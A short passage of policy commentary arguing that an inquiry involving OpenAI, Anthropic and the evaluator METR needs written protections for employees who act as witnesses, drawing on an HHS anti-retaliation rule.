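Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who knows only that METR's contact lost his job may hesitate to answer an investigator's questions. The HHS rule requires institutions to take reasonable steps to protect good-faith witnesses from retaliation. An inquiry based on a private agreement needs to put similar protection in writing before the first interview, including what staff may disclose and whom they can ask when unsure. Anthropic's permission for employees to share confidential information with METR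 covers part of this. Clear written terms also help the company, which can point to them if it later has to discipline someone for a genuine leak.
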